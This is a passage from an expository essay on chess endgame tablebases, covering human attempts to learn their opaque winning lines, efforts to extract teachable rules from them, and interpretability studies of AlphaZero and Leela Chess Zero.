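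A player can state the purpose of this manoeuvre and use it to find the next move, so these moves are not opaque. Forcing a well-defended rook into such a position is harder. One stubborn method is the third-rank defence, in which the rook stands on the third row from the edge, with its own king nearer the edge and the white king shut out on the other side. Rubery cites the grandmaster John Nunn on its practical value. In a standard example White can win in 19 moves, but must begin by moving the queen back from the seventh row to a more central square. If the black king then comes forward, queen checks drive the rook back to the second row, where the win is well known.

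Browne's success shows that a grandmaster can learn to beat perfect defence in this ending with at most a few weeks' study. The 19 wasted moves show that he often missed the fastest ones, and his success does not show that he could predict the table's moves. Not every grandmaster knows the ending well enough to win it. In 2001, Peter Svidler had the queen against Boris Gelfand in a position he could have won in 13 moves, but Gelfand drew under the fifty-move rule. Alexander Morozevich and Dmitry Jakovenko reached the same position with colours reversed in 2006 and also drew.

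### Two bishops against a knight

In April 1981 Thompson told John Roycroft, who edited the endgame magazine EG, that he was interested in using Belle for endgame research. Two years later he asked Roycroft which five-piece ending to examine. Roycroft chose two bishops against a knight (KBBKN). In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz had published a position from this ending in which Black's king and knight shelter near a corner, and had judged that White could not win. Every authority since had agreed.

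Roycroft had found a weakness in that verdict in 1972, when he showed that White can force Black out of the corner, but he could not tell whether Black could then set up the same defence in another corner. Thompson's table settled the question in 1983, when EG's *A Prophecy Fulfilled* reported that the bishops win against the Kling and Horwitz position and in the ending as a whole, apart from some exceptional short draws.

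Thompson also supplied ten printed versions of the longest line, the 66-move win. Before each move, the printout listed every alternative that led to a win of the same length, so Roycroft could see where the players had a choice and where they did not. He divided the play into five phases:

1. White's king travels to f1 or h3 to release the two bishops, which start hemmed in near a corner. This takes 11 or 12 moves, with almost no variation.
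2. After another 14 or 15 moves, Black takes refuge in the Kling and Horwitz position, in any one of the four corners.
3. White forces Black out into the open. The bishops can do this from several different squares.
4. Black tries to get free and to set up the defence again. White needs about 23 moves to prevent this and leave the black king at the edge near a corner, with its knight beside it.
5. White wins the knight in about 12 more moves, whether it stays near its king or runs away.

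Roycroft found the fourth phase the hardest. No book contained its moves, and he described them as marked at times by "excruciating slowness and mystery". Black often seemed about to escape.

He could still explain what the phase achieves, though not how each move helps. Krabbé could not explain even what most of the 549-move mate achieves. In this phase, White stops Black from rebuilding the defence, which settles the question that Roycroft had left open in 1972. But a player told only to keep Black out of the corners would still have to choose among many bishop and king moves that all seem to do so.

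Roycroft then spent about a year trying to master the ending, and described the attempt in *Expert against Oracle* (1988). He had only limited success, although he had spent much longer on the problem than Browne, could consult the correct moves, and had worked out the phases himself. His experience suggests that players who have seen correct play and know its main stages still cannot reproduce it without an explanation detailed enough to help them choose individual moves.

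The attempt is weaker evidence about what people in general could learn, because Roycroft was only one learner and his expertise was in composed endgame problems, not tournament play. A stronger player or someone with a good textbook might have done better. Browne also had an easier endgame to learn. In queen against rook, he could aim for positions that players had understood for two hundred years, whereas nobody had described the middle of the KBBKN win before 1983.

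### A model player that makes mistakes

One match isn't enough to separate an ending's difficulty from the player's skill. Guy Haworth's *Reference Fallible Endgame Play* (2003) proposed a way to do this, using a range of artificial players that choose moves partly at random. Andrist and Haworth later applied the model to KBBKN (king and two bishops against king and knight).

Each model player has a competence c. Suppose a winning move leads to a position d moves from conversion. In the version used for KBBKN, the player gives that move the weight

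(d + 1)^(−c)

and then picks a move with probability proportional to its weight. When c is 0, every move is equally likely. As c increases, the player chooses the fastest moves more and more often, and in the limit it never errs.

For example, suppose a player with c = 20 has two moves, one leading to depth 10 and the other to depth 12. The player is (13/11)^20, or about 28, times as likely to choose the better move as the other. If the depths are 40 and 42, the player is only about 2.6 times as likely to choose the better move, although the worse one still lengthens the win by two moves.

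A program can also run the calculation in reverse to estimate c from a human player's moves. It starts with a range of possible values, treats them as equally likely, and updates the probabilities after each move. Browne's games gave a value of about 19, the highest that Andrist and Haworth had measured for a fallible player. The grandmasters David Bronstein and Jan Timman each had values of about 15 when attacking in KBBKN. These figures come from a few games in different endings, and Browne had prepared specially for his second game, so they do not show that he was the better endgame player.

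Andrist and Haworth tested the model with 2,000 games of queen against rook, starting from the same two positions that Browne had faced. The attacker had c = 20 and the defender played perfectly. The attacker needed 95.6 moves on average, close to the theoretical prediction of 97.2, and its wins took between 37 and 395 moves. Browne's 50 moves were much better than average for a model player of about his measured competence, though one game cannot show whether this came from luck or method.

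With two bishops against a knight, the same model player needs an average of 3,444 moves when it starts 31 moves from conversion, about 35 times as many as with queen against rook from the same depth. The number of moves to the goal is therefore a poor measure of how hard a position is to win.

In the KBBKN win, the model has the most difficulty making progress in the middle, when it is neither very far from conversion nor very close to it. Many moves there are almost as good as the best one, so the player has little to guide its choice. Roycroft's fourth phase also falls in the middle, roughly between 35 and 12 moves from the capture of the knight. The model does not measure mystery, but this result fits Roycroft's account. A long list of nearly equal moves gives a student little help, since no single move stands out as the one to explain.

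In their model, Andrist and Haworth assume that the attacker never gives away the win and that there is no fifty-move rule. Under those assumptions, even a very weak player eventually wins, because at some point it happens to play a long enough run of good moves. It has no plan that could explain the win, since each choice is independent of the last. But it must still avoid every move that throws away the win, and it identifies those moves using a table that a person at the board doesn't have.

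### Millions of endgame decisions

Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2016), in *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection*, measured human mistakes on a much larger scale. They extracted every position with six or fewer pieces from about 200 million amateur games on an online chess server and about one million games by top tournament players. They left out positions where the player to move was already lost and checked the moves played in the rest against a tablebase, which gave them 24.6 million amateur decisions and 880,000 by top players.

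A move counted as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The study's simplest measure of difficulty, blunder potential, is the share of legal moves that are blunders. If a position has 20 legal moves and 18 are blunders, its blunder potential is 0.9, and a player choosing at random would blunder 90 percent of the time.

The results roughly fit a simple formula. Suppose a player is k times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder. With blunder potential β, the chance of a blunder is then

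β / (k − (k − 1)β)

The best fit was k = 15 for the amateurs and k = 100 for the top players. When half the legal moves are blunders, the formula gives a blunder rate of about 6 percent for amateurs and 1 percent for top players. When nine moves in ten are blunders, the rates rise to about 38 and 8 percent.

The position affected the error rate more than the player's skill did. Among amateurs rated between 1200 and 1800, a 0.2 increase in blunder potential raised the error rate more than a 600-point drop in rating. A player rated 600 points above an opponent would expect to score about 97 percent in a match. Players rated 2700, who are among the best in the world, blundered more often at a blunder potential of 0.9 than amateurs rated 1200 did at 0.3.

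Some positions occurred thousands of times, so Anderson and colleagues could compare players of different strengths on the same problem. Stronger players usually made fewer mistakes, but in a few common positions skill made no difference, and in others stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. In the examples they give of this reversal, the player to move had a forced win and was in no danger of losing, so the stronger players had nothing to gain by giving it up. Experience may teach a habit that fails in these positions, but the study did not test this.

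More thinking time did not help much. In three-minute games, the error rate rose sharply when players had only a few seconds left, but it was nearly flat when they had more than about ten seconds. Even in the same position, players who spent longer on a move blundered more often, probably because those who did not know what to do took longer.

These figures measure whether players keep a win or draw, not whether they make progress fast enough, which was Browne's main difficulty in the first game. Anderson and colleagues also took their positions from real games, where endings like the 549-move mate almost never occur.

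More recent work supports the broader point that a position's value is different from its difficulty for people. *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal* (Park, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, examined 1,661 opening positions that the engine Stockfish rates as almost exactly equal. After allowing for players' ratings, Park found that people scored slightly better with one side in many of these positions, typically by about two percentage points. The same positions favoured the same sides when he repeated the measurement with a separate set of player accounts. An engine's rating of an opening is only an estimate, so this is not a test against perfect play. Players also choose their openings, and those who choose a line may be unusually good at it.

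### When people come close to the table

The strongest evidence that people can master a long technical win comes from a game played before anyone had computed a tablebase for that endgame. At a 1979 world championship qualifying tournament in Rio de Janeiro, Timman had a rook and pawn against Dragoljub Velimirović's bishop and pawn, with the pawns blocking each other on a2 and a3. Müller and Haworth later checked the game against tablebases in *Rook versus Bishop* (2013).

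Velimirović could have drawn until move 68, when he put his king on the wrong square. Timman was then 36 moves from capturing the pawn or bishop or giving mate. His next 35 moves delayed this by only nine moves in total, and Müller and Haworth's notes show that 27 of the 35 were as fast as any available. Velimirović resigned before he could claim a fifty-move draw.

Timman worked out part of this away from the board, analysing the game with the grandmaster Ulf Andersson during its three adjournments. They also used and improved published analysis from 1948. But this was human analysis, and Timman could explain some of it. He worked out which squares were safe for Black's king, and showed that White could not always reach the positions recommended in the earlier analysis. The blocked pawns probably helped too, because they gave White a fixed target, which KBBKN and the longest pawnless wins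 lack.

Karsten Müller and Haworth describe some fights between rook and bishop as "incomprehensible to the human eye". In one of their examples, Müller himself, a grandmaster and endgame author, had written many times that Black could hold a certain position from a 1989 game between Sergei Tiviakov and Korsunsky. In 2012 the English player Jonathan Hawkins pointed out that White can win it. In one line White exchanges a pair of pawns, which would normally help the defender by leaving less material on the board. The rook then needs up to fifty more moves to overcome the bishop.

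Müller had not predicted that White could win, and he was able to explain the main idea only after someone else had found it. He can now explain part of the win: White threatens to bring the king to c6, which would effectively decide the game. During the long fight after the exchange, however, White's king goes to f5, a move that Müller and Haworth call "really extraordinary".

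## Attempts to turn tablebases into rules people can follow

Müller understood part of the rook's win only after Hawkins pointed it out. Other opaque moves may also have explanations that nobody has written yet, or they may have none short enough for a person to use. Since the late 1970s, researchers have tried to find out which by extracting rules from tablebases, either by hand or with learning programs.

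### Donald Michie's human window

Much of this work goes back to Donald Michie, a British pioneer of artificial intelligence who used chess endgames as test problems. *The Creative Computer* (Michie and Johnston, 1984) describes how Thompson brought his table for queen against rook (KQKR) to a computing conference in Toronto in 1977. He invited Hans Berliner, a former world correspondence champion, and Lawrence Day, the Canadian champion, to try to beat it with the queen. Neither could win, even after many attempts.

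Players learn to keep the rook close to its king in this ending, but the table's moves repeatedly separated them. Berliner and Day wanted to know the ideas behind the defence. Thompson could not explain them, and the program stored only positions and moves.

Michie concluded that a program must meet two conditions before a person can follow it. Van Emden and Vellino, in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*, set these out by comparing two extreme ways to play KQKR:

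- A complete table needs almost no calculation. Anyone could look up a position in a printed copy and play the move, but the entry gives no reason for it.
- A complete search needs almost no memory. The program consists of the rules of chess and an instruction to try everything, so a person can understand it and check that it is correct. But nobody could carry it out, because the lines run far beyond the few moves a person can hold in mind.

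The human window is the range of programs between these extremes that a person can both understand and carry out.

Michie and Johnston estimate that a person can store about 10^10 bits by the age of 50 and keep about seven items in short-term memory. Even at one bit per position, the seven-piece tables would need more than 40,000 times what a person can store. The KQKR table, with about four million entries, would fit, but someone who memorised it would still not know why any of the moves were good.

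Van Emden and Vellino describe two kinds of program that lie between the extremes. One groups positions by shared features and assigns each group a move. The other assigns each group an intermediate goal, such as driving the king to the edge, and searches a few moves ahead for a way to reach it. They argue that in an idealised computer market these programs would be the cheapest to run, since they need neither a huge memory nor a very fast processor.

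A program whose size falls between that of a table and a full search can still be unreadable if it is a list of a thousand arbitrary conditions. Michie (1982), in *Experiments on the Mechanization of Game-learning*, therefore treated intelligibility to the user as a separate aim of machine learning, alongside accuracy and efficiency.

### Explanation as compression

Treating an explanation as a form of compression is one way to make the question precise. Michie and Johnston illustrate compression with strings of sixteen binary digits. The string 0101010101010101 shortens to "01, eight times". Most strings of that length have no such pattern and have to be written out in full.

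A rule explains a tablebase if it is much shorter than the table, it wins from every won position whatever the defender plays, and a person can apply it during a game. Shortness alone is not enough, because the program that builds a tablebase by retrograde analysis is short and regenerates every entry, but it doesn't help anyone at the board.

A rule that only has to win can be shorter than one that has to win as fast as possible. Suppose White has m legal moves in a position and a of them are acceptable. Without any pattern to exploit, pointing to an acceptable move takes about

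log₂(m / a)

bits. If White has 32 legal moves and only one is fastest, this comes to 5 bits. If eight moves are good enough, it comes to 2 bits. Over a million positions the difference is three million bits. The real saving is smaller, because some combinations of moves that merely keep the win go round in circles.

Rules drawn from a tablebase can be for identifying won positions or for winning them. A player may know a perfect rule for identifying won positions and still have no idea how to make progress in them, so finding such a rule does not settle whether the opaque moves can be explained.

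### Accurate trees that nobody could read

Most early learning programs compressed results. J. Ross Quinlan's program ID3 built a decision tree, a chain of questions about a position that ends in a verdict. A person supplied the possible questions, called attributes, and the program selected which to use and in what order.

ID3 chose the question that left the least uncertainty. Suppose a sample holds eight positions, four won and four drawn, which is one bit of uncertainty per position. One question separates out three positions, all won. The other five are one win and four draws, with 0.72 bits of uncertainty each. The average over all eight is now 5/8 × 0.72 = 0.45 bits, so the question has removed 0.55 bits. The program kept splitting the groups this way until each held only wins or only draws.

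Quinlan's program built a decision tree from a small sample of positions, so it didn't need to process the whole table at once. It tested the tree on the other positions, added some of those the tree got wrong to the sample, and built a new tree. Shapiro reports in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* (1983) that Quinlan's trees ran five times as fast as the best descriptions written by people.

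Such decision trees were opaque to their users, so Shapiro's thesis proposed structured induction, in which a chess expert first divides the problem into smaller ones. The program then learns a small tree for each part, and another tree combines the answers.

He tried this on king and pawn against king (KPK) with Black to move. The subproblems include whether the pawn can simply run to promotion and whether it stands on the edge of the board, where wins are harder. Players have a readable rule for the running pawn. They picture a square with the pawn's path as one side and see whether the black king can step into it. For example, a white pawn on b4 with its king far away needs four moves to promote on b8. If Black moves first, a king on g4 catches the pawn by going to f5, e6, d7 and c7, and then takes the new queen. A king on h4 arrives one move too late.

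Haworth and M. Velliste, in a 1998 article on endgames and neural networks, cite a count showing that in 75.7 percent of White's wins in this ending with Black to move, White only has to run the pawn. The other wins are harder than they look. Haworth and Velliste note that as programmers added rules, they kept finding positions the rules did not cover. For example, with the white king on d1, the pawn on c3 and the black king on f8, White wins by moving the king to c2 but only draws by moving it to d2.

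Shapiro's other ending was a white pawn on a7, one step from promotion, against a rook, with White to move. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion, supplied examples. The solution used nine small trees on four levels. They tested conditions a player would recognise, such as whether White can safely capture the rook, or whether Black can attack the white king along a line and win the piece behind it. According to Shapiro, players of international master standard find this classification difficult, and the structured rule classified every position correctly.

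He also had the program learn fifty trees for the same ending without the subproblems, and these were 100 percent correct too. The structure supplied by the expert therefore made the trees readable but no more accurate. This is good evidence that a table's results can have a readable description that a program does not find without help. It is weaker evidence that other people could learn from that description, since an expert who helped choose the subproblems will find them familiar. The trees also only decide whether White is winning, and do not show how to proceed in a long win.

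Haworth and Velliste tried neural networks on KPK, again to separate wins from draws. A network with 20 inputs, 10 units in a middle layer and one output has 221 weights, counting the thresholds, which take up 1,768 bits at eight bits each. A list of results for the 81,664 KPK positions with White to move needs one bit per position, about 46 times as much. But the weights are just numbers, so even a network that classified every position correctly would meet the condition on length without giving a player any rules to apply. Haworth and Velliste hoped that removing unimportant connections would make it easier to infer rules from what was left.

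### Programs that invent their own concepts

Shapiro relied on experts to supply the concepts, which does not work for an ending where experts have none. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) therefore wanted a program that could invent concepts from lists of piece positions alone.

Researchers started with the easy task of recognising illegal positions with king and rook against king. Stephen Muggleton's program CIGOL received two examples. One had the white king on c4, the rook on h1 and the black king on d5. The other had the rook on the same square and the kings on c5 and d6. Both are illegal because the kings stand next to each other.

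CIGOL first proposed that any position with the white king on the c-file, the black king on the d-file and the rook on h1 is illegal. The user rejected this. The program then proposed a new relation, labelled p39, that linked row 4 with row 5 and row 5 with row 6, and the user named it "adjacent" when prompted.

The program had found a useful relation that nobody had given it, though so far it held only for two pairs of rows. A person had to reject the false generalisation and recognise what the new relation meant. Michie and Hayes-Michie planned to set the same task to teenagers who didn't know chess, and *An Experimental Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Formalisms* (Muggleton, Bain and colleagues, 1989) later compared human and machine learning. Recognising an illegal position is still far from explaining a win, because it requires only the rules of the game, which already have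 a short description.

### An ordered list of goals for bishop and knight

In *Deriving Concepts and Strategies from Chess Tablebases* (2010), Matej Guid, Martin Možina, Aleksander Sadikov and Ivan Bratko tried to derive a method for winning with bishop and knight against a lone king (KBNK). This endgame takes up to 33 moves to win, and some grandmasters have failed to win it. White can force mate only in a corner of the bishop's colour, so a well-informed defender heads for one of the other two.

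Their approach combined a short search with a learning program that accepts reasons from an expert. In outline, it worked like this:

1. The expert describes positions by features such as the distance between the kings or the distance from the black king to the right corner.
2. The program looks for goals, stated in terms of these features, that White can force within a few moves. The tablebase shows whether reaching a goal brings mate closer.
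3. The program learns rules of the form "if these conditions hold, pursue this goal".
4. When a rule gives poor advice, the program shows the expert a position where it fails. The expert gives a reason in chess terms, which may require a new feature, and the program learns the rules again with that reason built in.
5. The goals go into an ordered list, with checkmate at the top. The player pursues the highest goal that is within reach.

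The expert puts the advice into words, and the tablebase checks it. The expert only has to say why one piece of advice is wrong in one position, rather than explain the whole ending at once, which experts find difficult.

The intermediate goals include driving the king to the edge, blocking its way to the wrong corner, pushing it towards the right one and shutting it into a small area there. A position from the last stage shows why such a goal is useful. White, to move, has a king on b6, a bishop on d7 and a knight on c5, and Black has a king on a8. The white king and bishop have already confined the black king to a8 and b8.

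White wants the knight on a6, but moving it there at once would be stalemate. White first makes a waiting move, bishop to e6, which keeps c8 guarded and forces the black king to b8. The knight then gives check on a6, the king has to return to a8, and the bishop mates on d5. No other line is faster, so a player who keeps the king confined and waits for the right moment to bring the knight mates as quickly here as with perfect play.

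Chess teachers who examined the derived instructions judged them suitable for teaching. This is some evidence that the instructions work, because teachers know what pupils can absorb, but pupils who learned from them and then beat a tablebase would be stronger evidence. The ending was also a favourable choice because textbooks had long described its main stages, which gave the experts many of the concepts they needed.

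### What experts extracted by hand

John Nunn, an English grandmaster with a doctorate in mathematics, produced the largest body of explanation by working directly with the tables. He wrote three books between 1992 and 1995 based on Thompson's five-piece tables. Haworth and Velliste describe the books as analysing more than twenty endgames and call them a prime example of what the tables make possible. They say Nunn corrected earlier textbooks, found new patterns and critical positions, and simplified the theory enough for practical play. They think a complete theory is possible for some endings, including rook against knight (KRKN) and two bishops against a knight (KBBKN).

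A list of critical positions, such as zugzwangs, can summarize a tablebase well. A player who knows a few dozen of these positions can aim for them and work out the moves in between. Nunn expected endgames to go on being explained "in more human friendly terms".

KRKN supports his optimism. Roycroft writes in *Expert against Oracle* that nobody fully understood the ending before it had a table. He nevertheless claimed to have mastered the won positions, and when Danny Kopec and Tim Niblett tested him against a table, he made no errors. The same expert later had only limited success with KBBKN after a year of study, so the difference probably lies in the endings.

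An attempt to explain queen against two bishops (KQKBB) went less well. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that Roycroft sent thirteen chess masters and analysts the longest win, which takes 71 moves, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied, all on condition of anonymity.

One of the three experts found no special phases in the win. Another divided it into phases that end around moves 5, 24 and 60. The third saw three phases, in which White frees the king, squeezes Black's pieces from both sides and then pushes them towards a corner "like a dog sending sheep into a pen", with boundaries after moves 10 and 43. If the play had natural divisions, the two experts who saw phases should have roughly agreed on the boundaries, but none match. This evidence is suggestive at best, because it comes from only two sets of phases for a single line.

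The master who gave the most detailed reply relied heavily on the idea of a squeeze, in which Black has to move and give ground, but conceded that it has no precise definition and that every white move might count as one. If so, the term cannot help a player choose a move. The master could name the individual manoeuvres but saw no way for a player to find them in the right order, and suspected that "there is no such organized pattern". Teachers would have to devise patterns, "real or imaginary".

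The results of KQKBB were much easier to summarize than the winning method. According to the same reply, Black's only real hope of a draw is a defensive formation that eighteenth-century analysts had already described; otherwise the queen wins, barring tactical accidents. A player can use this to judge when to keep trying, but not to choose a move.

### Longer wins that people can learn

A teachable method usually takes longer than perfect play, and the recurrence used to build a tablebase can measure how much longer. Let r be a rule that picks one white move in each position, and let D_r(p) be the number of plies to mate when White follows r and Black defends as long as possible. The rules for D(p), the length under perfect play, still apply, except that with White to move, D_r(p) = 1 + D_r(q), where q is the position after r's move.

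Following the rule lengthens the win by D_r(p) − D(p). If the rule lets Black escape or repeats positions endlessly, D_r(p) has no value and the rule fails from that position. A computer can therefore test any precisely stated rule against every possible defence.

In KPK, a player can follow a common rule and still win slightly more slowly than necessary. For example, White has a king on c4 and a pawn on b2, Black has a king on c8, and White is to move. The rule is to lead with the king and keep it ahead of the pawn. King moves to b5, b4 and c5 all follow it, and all three win, but Haworth and Velliste give b5 as the fastest. If White's king goes to b5 and Black's king replies to b7, White can advance the pawn two squares to b4. If White's king goes to b4 instead and Black gives the same reply, White needs another move to bring the king to b5. The kings then stand on the same squares in both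 lines with Black to move, but the pawn is on b4 in the first and still on b2 in the second. In this line the slower choice delays White by one move, which hardly matters.

The number of moves a player can waste under the fifty-move rule depends on the ending. From the hardest position, it is 50 minus the number of moves in the longest win.

| Endgame | Longest win, in moves | Moves to spare | What people have extracted |
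|---|---|---|---|
| KPK | 19, to promotion | Pawn moves restart the count | Complete rules for telling wins from draws |
| KQKR | 31 | 19 | Named target positions and ways to reach them |
| KBNK | 33 | 17 | An ordered list of goals |
| KBBKN | 66 | None | Phases, with little guidance on single moves in the hardest one |
| KQKBB | 71 | None | The main drawing formation, and phases on which experts differ |
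| KQNKRBN | 517, to conversion | None | No published method that covers the line |

Usable methods exist for the endings with shorter wins, but length is probably not the only reason. KPK, KBNK and KQKR also had well-known targets long before computers solved them. The master who suspected that KQKBB has no organised pattern thought players needed a procedure they could follow, even if it took longer than the computer's play.

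### Why a failed search for rules proves little

Someone who finds a short rule can prove that it works by checking it against the tablebase. No comparable test can show that a short rule doesn't exist, because there are too many possible rules to try. A 25-word sentence takes up roughly 1,000 bits in ordinary computer text, and there are about 10^301 bit strings of that length. The failures so far cover only the rules that a few people and programs considered.

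Programmers call it a clash when two positions have the same answers to every question on a learning program's list, but one is won and the other drawn. A clash proves only that no rule built from those questions alone can be right about both positions. A longer list might still distinguish them. When Guid and his colleagues asked an expert why a rule had failed, the expert could answer with a new feature that separated the two cases.

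Experts' opinions can also change quickly. In 1977 Berliner and Day could not understand the defence in KQKR, and Browne most likely beat the same table the following year. The much longer pawnless wins may be different. Nobody has yet produced a short method for them that works when tested against a tablebase, or shown that such a method is impossible.

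## What has been found inside neural chess engines

A neural engine gives researchers more to examine than a tablebase does. Between receiving a position and producing a move, its network computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers can record these numbers, compare them with ideas chess players use, and change them to see whether the engine picks a different move.

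Experiments on engines can show whether moves that look strange to an expert may come from a computation the expert could partly understand, though they cannot directly explain the record lines from tablebases.

### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. Its network takes a position and produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result. A separate tree search uses both to look ahead. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) studied the network without the search to find out whether it had learned concepts that human players use.

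Their main method was concept probing. Take material balance, the difference in value between the two sides' pieces, which a formula can compute for any position. The researchers fed about 100,000 positions from human games into the network and recorded the activations at one layer, or stage, of the computation. They then trained a simple predictor, called a probe, to recover the material balance from those activations alone:

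predicted value = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₆₃₈₄z₁₆₃₈₄ + b

Here the z's are the layer's 16,384 activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. A penalty keeps most of the weights at zero. The researchers tested the probe on 30,000 new positions.

The probe has to be simple because a powerful one could compute the concept directly from the positions of the pieces. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw position to see what the network's computation had added.

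They scored each probe by comparing its errors with those of a predictor that always guesses the average, with 1 as a perfect score. If guessing the average gives a total squared error of 100 and the probe gives 25, the score is 1 − 25/100 = 0.75.

The concepts included the terms that an older engine, Stockfish 8, used to evaluate positions, and 116 that the researchers wrote themselves, such as forks and pins. Probes recovered many of them. Once AlphaZero had completed 64,000 of its million training steps, the score for Stockfish's overall evaluation passed 0.75 by the tenth of the network's 20 layers. Probes could also detect whether the opponent was threatening mate in one, which suggests that the network computes at least one move ahead even without the search.

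Probes did poorly on other concepts, such as the number of pawns on the same colour of square as a bishop, and most of the other failures also involved pawns. This may be a limitation of the method, since a probe with few non-zero weights works poorly on information spread over many squares. Probes recovered threats and Stockfish's measure of material well from early layers but much less well from later ones, so the network had either discarded the information or stored it in a form that a simple probe cannot read.

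McGrath and colleagues looked at the positions where the probe's estimate of Stockfish's evaluation was furthest off. In all 12 where the estimate was too favourable to White, White could capture Black's queen. The probe made these errors because Stockfish's formula can leave such captures to its search, while AlphaZero's network has to account for some of them itself.

A successful probe shows that a layer contains information about a concept, but not that the network uses that information to choose moves. The probe may also be detecting something that usually accompanies the concept. Researchers can only probe for concepts they can already define, so the method cannot find a strategy that nobody has described.

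### Finding concepts that have no name

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to get around this by starting from AlphaZero's own choices. Their procedure had five main steps:

1. They collected positions from AlphaZero's games in which the final network and a version rated 75 points lower preferred different moves. Whatever explained the difference, AlphaZero had learned it late in training.
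2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search preferred and lines that it considered clearly worse, and recorded the activations along each.
3. They looked for a concept vector, a list of weights v for which v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻ at every step. Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred and the worse line, and v·z means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. For concepts that the preferred line avoids, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. Among the vectors that satisfied it, they chose the one with the smallest total weight.
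4. They tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final one in fewer than 20 percent of the concept's test positions. They trained it on other examples of the concept and tested it again.
5. They kept only concepts that seemed new to people. To measure this, they tried to rebuild each vector from patterns of activations in AlphaZero's games and then from patterns in human games. A concept passed if AlphaZero's patterns always gave the smaller error.

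A vector of zeros would satisfy the condition in step 3 as printed, so the actual computation presumably requires some minimum difference between the lines.

The limit on what the student could already know removed 97.6 percent of the candidate concepts, and the novelty test removed 27.1 percent of the rest, leaving about 17 of every 1,000. Students learned much more from examples of a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games, which suggests that the examples share something a network can learn.

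Schut and colleagues also tested vectors for known themes, such as placing a rook on an open column. When they pushed the network's activations along a theme's vector, the network solved more puzzles on that theme. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because it shows the vector can affect which move the network chooses.

The novelty test is less convincing, because a concept can pass by being slightly easier to rebuild from AlphaZero's games than from human games, even if strong players know it well. The method also doesn't produce descriptions in words. Schut and colleagues call one concept "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", which is too vague to help a player choose a move.

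### Teaching the concepts to four grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tried to teach the concepts to Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each grandmaster worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept, and spent about two hours looking for the best moves. They then spent an hour studying AlphaZero's moves and main lines for the same puzzles, and another two hours on new puzzles for the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles belonged together.

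An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move and the grandmaster's notes did not give faulty reasons for it. The journal version of the study, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), gives the scores without naming the players.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
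| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25 percent) | 24 of 51 (47 percent) |

All four improved, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If rises and falls were equally likely, there would still be eight or more rises among the ten changes about one time in 18.

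The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain about seven standard errors above zero. That standard error seems too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and eight rose, three stayed the same and two fell, so an average gain of 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. That puts the gain less than three standard errors above zero, which is still some evidence of improvement but much weaker evidence than the paper claims.

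The trial also had no control group. When Schut and colleagues taught the student networks, they compared examples of a concept with random positions, but they made no such comparison for the grandmasters. After an hour with AlphaZero's solutions, the players may simply have learned to consider slower and stranger moves in any puzzle. In the journal version, Schut and colleagues mention this possibility and argue that players at this level already look for such moves. The researchers could have tested this with a second group that studied solutions for unrelated concepts.

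The players' difficulty may also have been with calculation rather than concepts. *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a blog post on Lichess, discusses a puzzle in which the grandmaster developed a bishop to e3, a natural move. AlphaZero first puts the bishop on g5, where Black can chase it away with a pawn move to h6, and only then retreats it to e3. This seems to waste a move, but the pawn on h6 weakens Black's king. In one line, White can then give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, while the same sacrifice loses without the pawn on h6. The post points out that players already know the idea of provoking a weakness, and may miss the move because they don't calculate far enough to see that it works here.

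The grandmasters' notes give this objection some support. After the lesson, players often mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. One considered advancing a pawn to a4 but rejected it because Black's rook could go to c5. AlphaZero continued the line and judged the rook to be badly placed there.

After seeing AlphaZero's lines, the grandmaster could explain that the odd-looking bishop move provokes the pawn, makes one of Black's plans less effective and gives White's own pawns a target. Krabbé could not explain most of the 549-move mate in this way, even with the complete line in front of him.

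### Evidence that Leela looks ahead

Probing suggested that AlphaZero's network looks one move ahead. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found stronger evidence of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero by changing the activations. They switched off Leela's search and studied only the network that proposes moves, which is rated above 2600 on Lichess by itself. It is a transformer, like the networks behind language models, and keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

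"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" starts with 900,000 puzzles, each with a single winning move. It keeps the roughly 22,500 that Leela solved and a weaker network did not, because these were more likely to need look-ahead. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and White mates by moving the rook to h4. If Leela calculates the mate before choosing the knight move, information about h4 should affect its choice.

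The main experiment used activation patching. The researchers made a small change to each position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered Leela's top move but had little effect on the weaker network. They ran Leela on the original position and replaced the activations for one square, at one layer, with those from the changed position. If this lowered the probability Leela gave the right move, the original activations had carried information Leela needed to choose it.

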